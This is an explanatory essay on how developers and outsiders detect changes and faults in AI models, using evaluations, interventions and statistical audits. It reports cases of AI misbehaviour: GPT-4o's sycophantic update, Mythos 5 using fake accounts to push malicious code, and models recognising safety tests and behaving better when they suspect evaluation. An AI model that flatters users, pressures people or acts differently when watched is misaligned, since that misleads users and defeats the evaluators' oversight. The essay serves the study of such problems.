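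In the tests, the tools could only read activations, because a tool that could alter them would in effect be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The behaviours were also fairly simple, and the tools might do better on complicated ones. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools useful for questions that editing the prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model answered differently because it recognised a test without saying so. But they advise treating causal claims based on these readings as only suggestive.

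### When a difference is profound

An internal difference should be called profound when intervening on it changes behaviour in a situation that matters. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two networks can match on everything observed and still respond differently to an intervention. A large distance or a low CKA is a reason to try an intervention but can't replace one.

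The most direct intervention is to copy the original model's activations into the new version at the point where they differ, and see whether its behaviour moves back towards the original's. A random change of the same size serves as a control, as in Hu's experiment. Copying works only if corresponding units have the same function in both models, which is likely after a short fine-tuning. Copying between separately trained networks could cause failures even if both solve the problem in the same way.

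A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. Later layers can compensate for the change, as they do when researchers silence an attention layer, and the difference between the two versions may matter only on inputs nobody has tried.

Whether an internal difference matters depends on what people will do with the model. The difference between the two skull networks matters a great deal to someone who wants to adjust the picture by changing the weights, but not to someone who only wants a picture of a skull. Blackwell reports that partly undoing the internal change in the model trained on general instructions moved its outputs back towards the original model's. The post describes no such test for the model trained on advertising copy, so that model's ratio of 340 could reflect a new ability or features that don't affect what it writes.

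## Released models whose scores did not show the change

Researchers who plant a change in a model know what to look for, but when a company updates a model that millions of people use, nobody knows what, if anything, has gone wrong. A few developers have published accounts of faulty updates, including which tests the updates passed and how the faults were discovered.

### A model that flattered its users

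On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

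The update's scores on fixed sets of questions, which covered subjects such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. Users given the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of other users, seemed to like it. The only doubts came from the company's expert testers, some of whom said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

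No test in the release process measured sycophancy. A simple test would be to show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its verdicts. Maths and coding questions can't reveal this bias, because the user has no stake in the answer.

The A/B test missed the problem for a different reason. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test measured the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test, whether it is being useful or flattering people. The damaged OLMoE model had a similar advantage when researchers retrained it on questions like those in its test.

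OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to weaken the main reward that had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and its post reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the evidence about the cause is weaker than the evidence about the tests.

### Faults around the model

A company can also make a model's answers worse without retraining it. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, complained of poorer answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says the complaints looked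 like normal variation at first.

The routing fault worsened on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed requests. The change sent more short requests to servers meant for very long inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the fault affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour. On Google Cloud's service, it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

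An average score can easily hide a fault like this. Suppose that wrongly routed requests were 10 points less accurate. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were wrongly routed, accuracy over all requests would have fallen by only 1.6 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with a score of about 70%, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a drop of that size would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. A tester who ran 2,100 questions through Google's service would have had less than a 1% chance of having even one routed to the wrong server. Tests that Anthropic ran before release could not have found a fault that arose later.

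A second series of complaints followed in spring 2026, this time about the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | Period | Checks before release | What revealed the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower scores, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed | User complaints |
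| Old reasoning deleted after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff | User complaints, then more than a week of investigation |
| Word limits added to the instructions | 16 to 20 April | No decline in the chosen tests over several weeks | A broader set of tests, run during the investigation |

The tests detected the first change, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The second was a programming error. The software was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model continued to work, with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

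A test that starts a new session for every question can't catch this error. Similarly, the frontal patient Z.P. passed question-and-answer tests because his difficulty appeared only when he had to act on an instruction after doing something else. Two unrelated experiments also made the Claude Code error harder for staff to reproduce. One, a change in how the software displayed reasoning, suppressed the error in most sessions.

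To find the third problem, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran more tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One poor result among many could be chance, but a similar drop in both models makes that less likely. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes these instructions.

The three changes altered what the models received and how long they reasoned, but not their weights. Such changes are enough to alter how the whole system produces its answers. The same models did not get worse for customers who used them directly through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

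### Checking a service from outside

Anthropic also stated in 2025 that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). Customers can't inspect the servers, but they can test whether a service's answers still resemble those of the advertised model.

A single different answer is weak evidence that a model has changed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The tester has to ask the model and a reference copy the same question many times and compare how often each answer occurs.

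Suppose the tester asks the reference copy and the service to name a colour 100 times each. The reference copy answers "blue" 60 times and "red" 40 times, while the service answers "blue" 45 times and "red" 55 times. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the tester pools the 200 answers, deals them at random into two groups of 100, and repeats this thousands of times. A gap of 15 or more appears in about 5% of the deals. This is called a *permutation test*, and it works with any measure of the difference between two sets of answers.

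One such measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which uses a score for how similar two answers are:

squared discrepancy = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If identical answers score 1 and different answers score 0, the result for the colours is 0.52 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.045. Identical distributions would give 0, apart from chance variation. Long answers are rarely identical, so the tester needs a graded score for them, such as the share of positions at which two answers have the same character.

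This method is much better at detecting a complete replacement than an occasional fault. If the service has switched entirely to a model that says "blue" 45% of the time instead of 60%, about 170 answers from each side give an 80% chance of detecting the switch. If only 16% of requests reach the other model, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 2.4, and the tester needs about 6,600 answers from each side for the same chance of detection. For a fault that peaks for an hour, the tester would have to collect these answers within that hour.

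A tester who checks every day also has to allow for false alarms. With a 5% threshold, a service that never changes would still fail the test about 18 times a year. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires more answers to detect the same change.

A real difference is not necessarily a fault. The provider may have rounded the weights to save money, changed the hidden instructions, or adjusted how randomly the model picks its words. In Felicio's experiments with altered copies, changed answers also showed that something was different but not what.

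Anyone can run a reference copy of an open model, but a customer of a closed model can only compare its current answers with ones saved earlier. In that case, the test measures change since those answers were saved and can't establish which model the service was running at that time.

The tester also has to check the product that people use. In spring 2026, even a perfect audit of Anthropic's API would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results. A dishonest provider could also recognise the audit's questions and send only those to the right model.

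### Good conduct with two explanations

A model can also recognise a test without help from its provider. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said its newer models can often recognise tests too.

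The 96% figure alone does not measure how well the model distinguishes tests from real use, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test when real users are asking. If it does so in 90% of real conversations, the suspicion is almost useless as a signal, whereas a rate of 5% would mean the model can tell the two apart very well. The model may also consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought.

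But good results are harder to interpret when models often suspect they are being tested. A new model may behave better than the last one because training improved its behaviour everywhere, or because it got better at noticing tests and behaves well only when it notices one. Both would produce the same score, and by the identifiability theorem, no number of such tests can distinguish them.

In an AISI evaluation, the earlier model Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated.

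Anthropic has tried to measure test recognition from inside its models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internals examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect recognition of the test to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that scored this high:

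| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether recognition made the model's conduct better or worse, or by how much. The score has a further weakness, because the judge infers a causal link from readings of the model's internals. Karvonen's team found such readings of little use for predicting what would change a model's behaviour.

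Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent review of the company's safety report, tentatively agrees. For Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic reported that internal activity seemed largely able to separate tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

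Counting a model's remarks about being tested is not a reliable alternative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always say so when it recognised a test. The count can also rise for unrelated reasons. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, made about 30% more remarks about being in a test than Opus 4.6 did, but according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

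Intervening on a model's recognition that it is being tested is more informative. akulakov reports in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* that when Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with this recognition in Mythos Preview, the model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse and slightly more deceptive. This suggests that part of its good conduct depended on recognising the test. As in Hu's experiment, the inference needs a control, which here would suppress unrelated activity of the same size.

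### Test recognition or test format

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open models could classify each of 500 conversations as a test or real use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

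Much of this apparent recognition may be a response to format. Benchmark questions often have a tidy layout and lettered options, and real users seldom write that way. Suppose 90% of the tests in a collection look like benchmark questions, and only 10% of the real conversations do. A model that labels everything with that look a test, and everything else a real conversation, will be right 90% of the time without understanding the purpose of any of them.

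To separate format from purpose, Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts that combined both formats with both purposes, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both models labelled almost everything in benchmark format as a test, including the real requests.

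Some rewordings pushed the models' judgements of whether they were in a test below chance, but activation classifiers could still separate tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.98. A classifier can detect information that a model never uses, so Nayan and colleagues also altered the activations directly. This changed the models' behaviour on three other tasks, while random alterations did not. Asking a model whether it is in a test can therefore fail to reveal an internal distinction that can influence its behaviour.

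Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In one study, 35 models received 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, they complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% when the introduction said the situation was real, and 13.2% when it said a grader would assess the answer. If models were cautious only when they believed they were in a test, being told the situation was real should have made them comply more often. Both introductions may simply have signalled that the request should be taken seriously.

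The scoring method nearly hid these effects. A program that looked for typical refusal phrases found one significant effect in 140 comparisons, while a language model that judged the same kind of answers found 21. Results hardly varied for harmless requests that stayed identical in every condition, so noise in the procedure probably does not explain the effects.

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) also made tests look more like real use, and the models again behaved better. It used 371 role-play scenes in which a model could answer honestly or deceptively. A language model rewrote each scene in seven ways to make it more natural, and an activation classifier picked the version that looked most like real use. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13 points.

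This suggests that a test can make a model look worse than it is in real use, as well as better. But besides removing signs of a test, the rewriting changed what the model was asked to do. In one original scene, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumours about a colleague, so a deceptive answer may only be good acting. In the new version, a user competing with that colleague for promotion asks for advice on how to undermine her. The models could have responded to the request for help with harming someone, without noticing whether they were being tested.

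The new versions were not very realistic either, with only 26.4% passing the classifier's threshold for real use, up from 14.8% of the originals. The classifier was also trained on a Llama model's activations, which Xiong and colleagues acknowledge may have exaggerated the effect on that model, the largest of the six. A cleaner experiment would keep the exact wording of each request and change only the material around it, such as the file names and the output of the model's tools.

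### Failures that nobody reports

Ordinary use exposes a model to far more situations than any test battery. Most test batteries would miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, but it will appear about ten times in a million conversations. Users also return to old sessions, combine features and ask for personal advice, and a developer may not have thought to test these uses.

But a fault becomes known only if someone notices it, reports it and persuades the company to investigate, and some faults are much more likely than others to reach that stage. A programmer has a reason to complain when an assistant forgets what it was doing, but a person who has just received flattering advice may not, and many such people would have given GPT-4o's update a thumbs-up. Anthropic found the 3% drop in Claude Code because it was already investigating other complaints.

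We can't calculate a failure rate from published cases. OpenAI wrote that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. One had a known sycophancy problem, but the failure rate could be higher than one in five because the others may have had faults that users never noticed. Complaints don't prove that there is a fault, either. Anthropic says it had trouble at first distinguishing the Claude Code reports from the usual variation in user feedback.

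A developer could estimate how many faults go unnoticed by planting some. It could give staff volunteers a version with 20 planted faults, without saying what they are, and count how many they report. If they report only five, real users have probably reported only a minority of faults too. The estimate would be too low if the planted faults were easier to notice than accidental ones.
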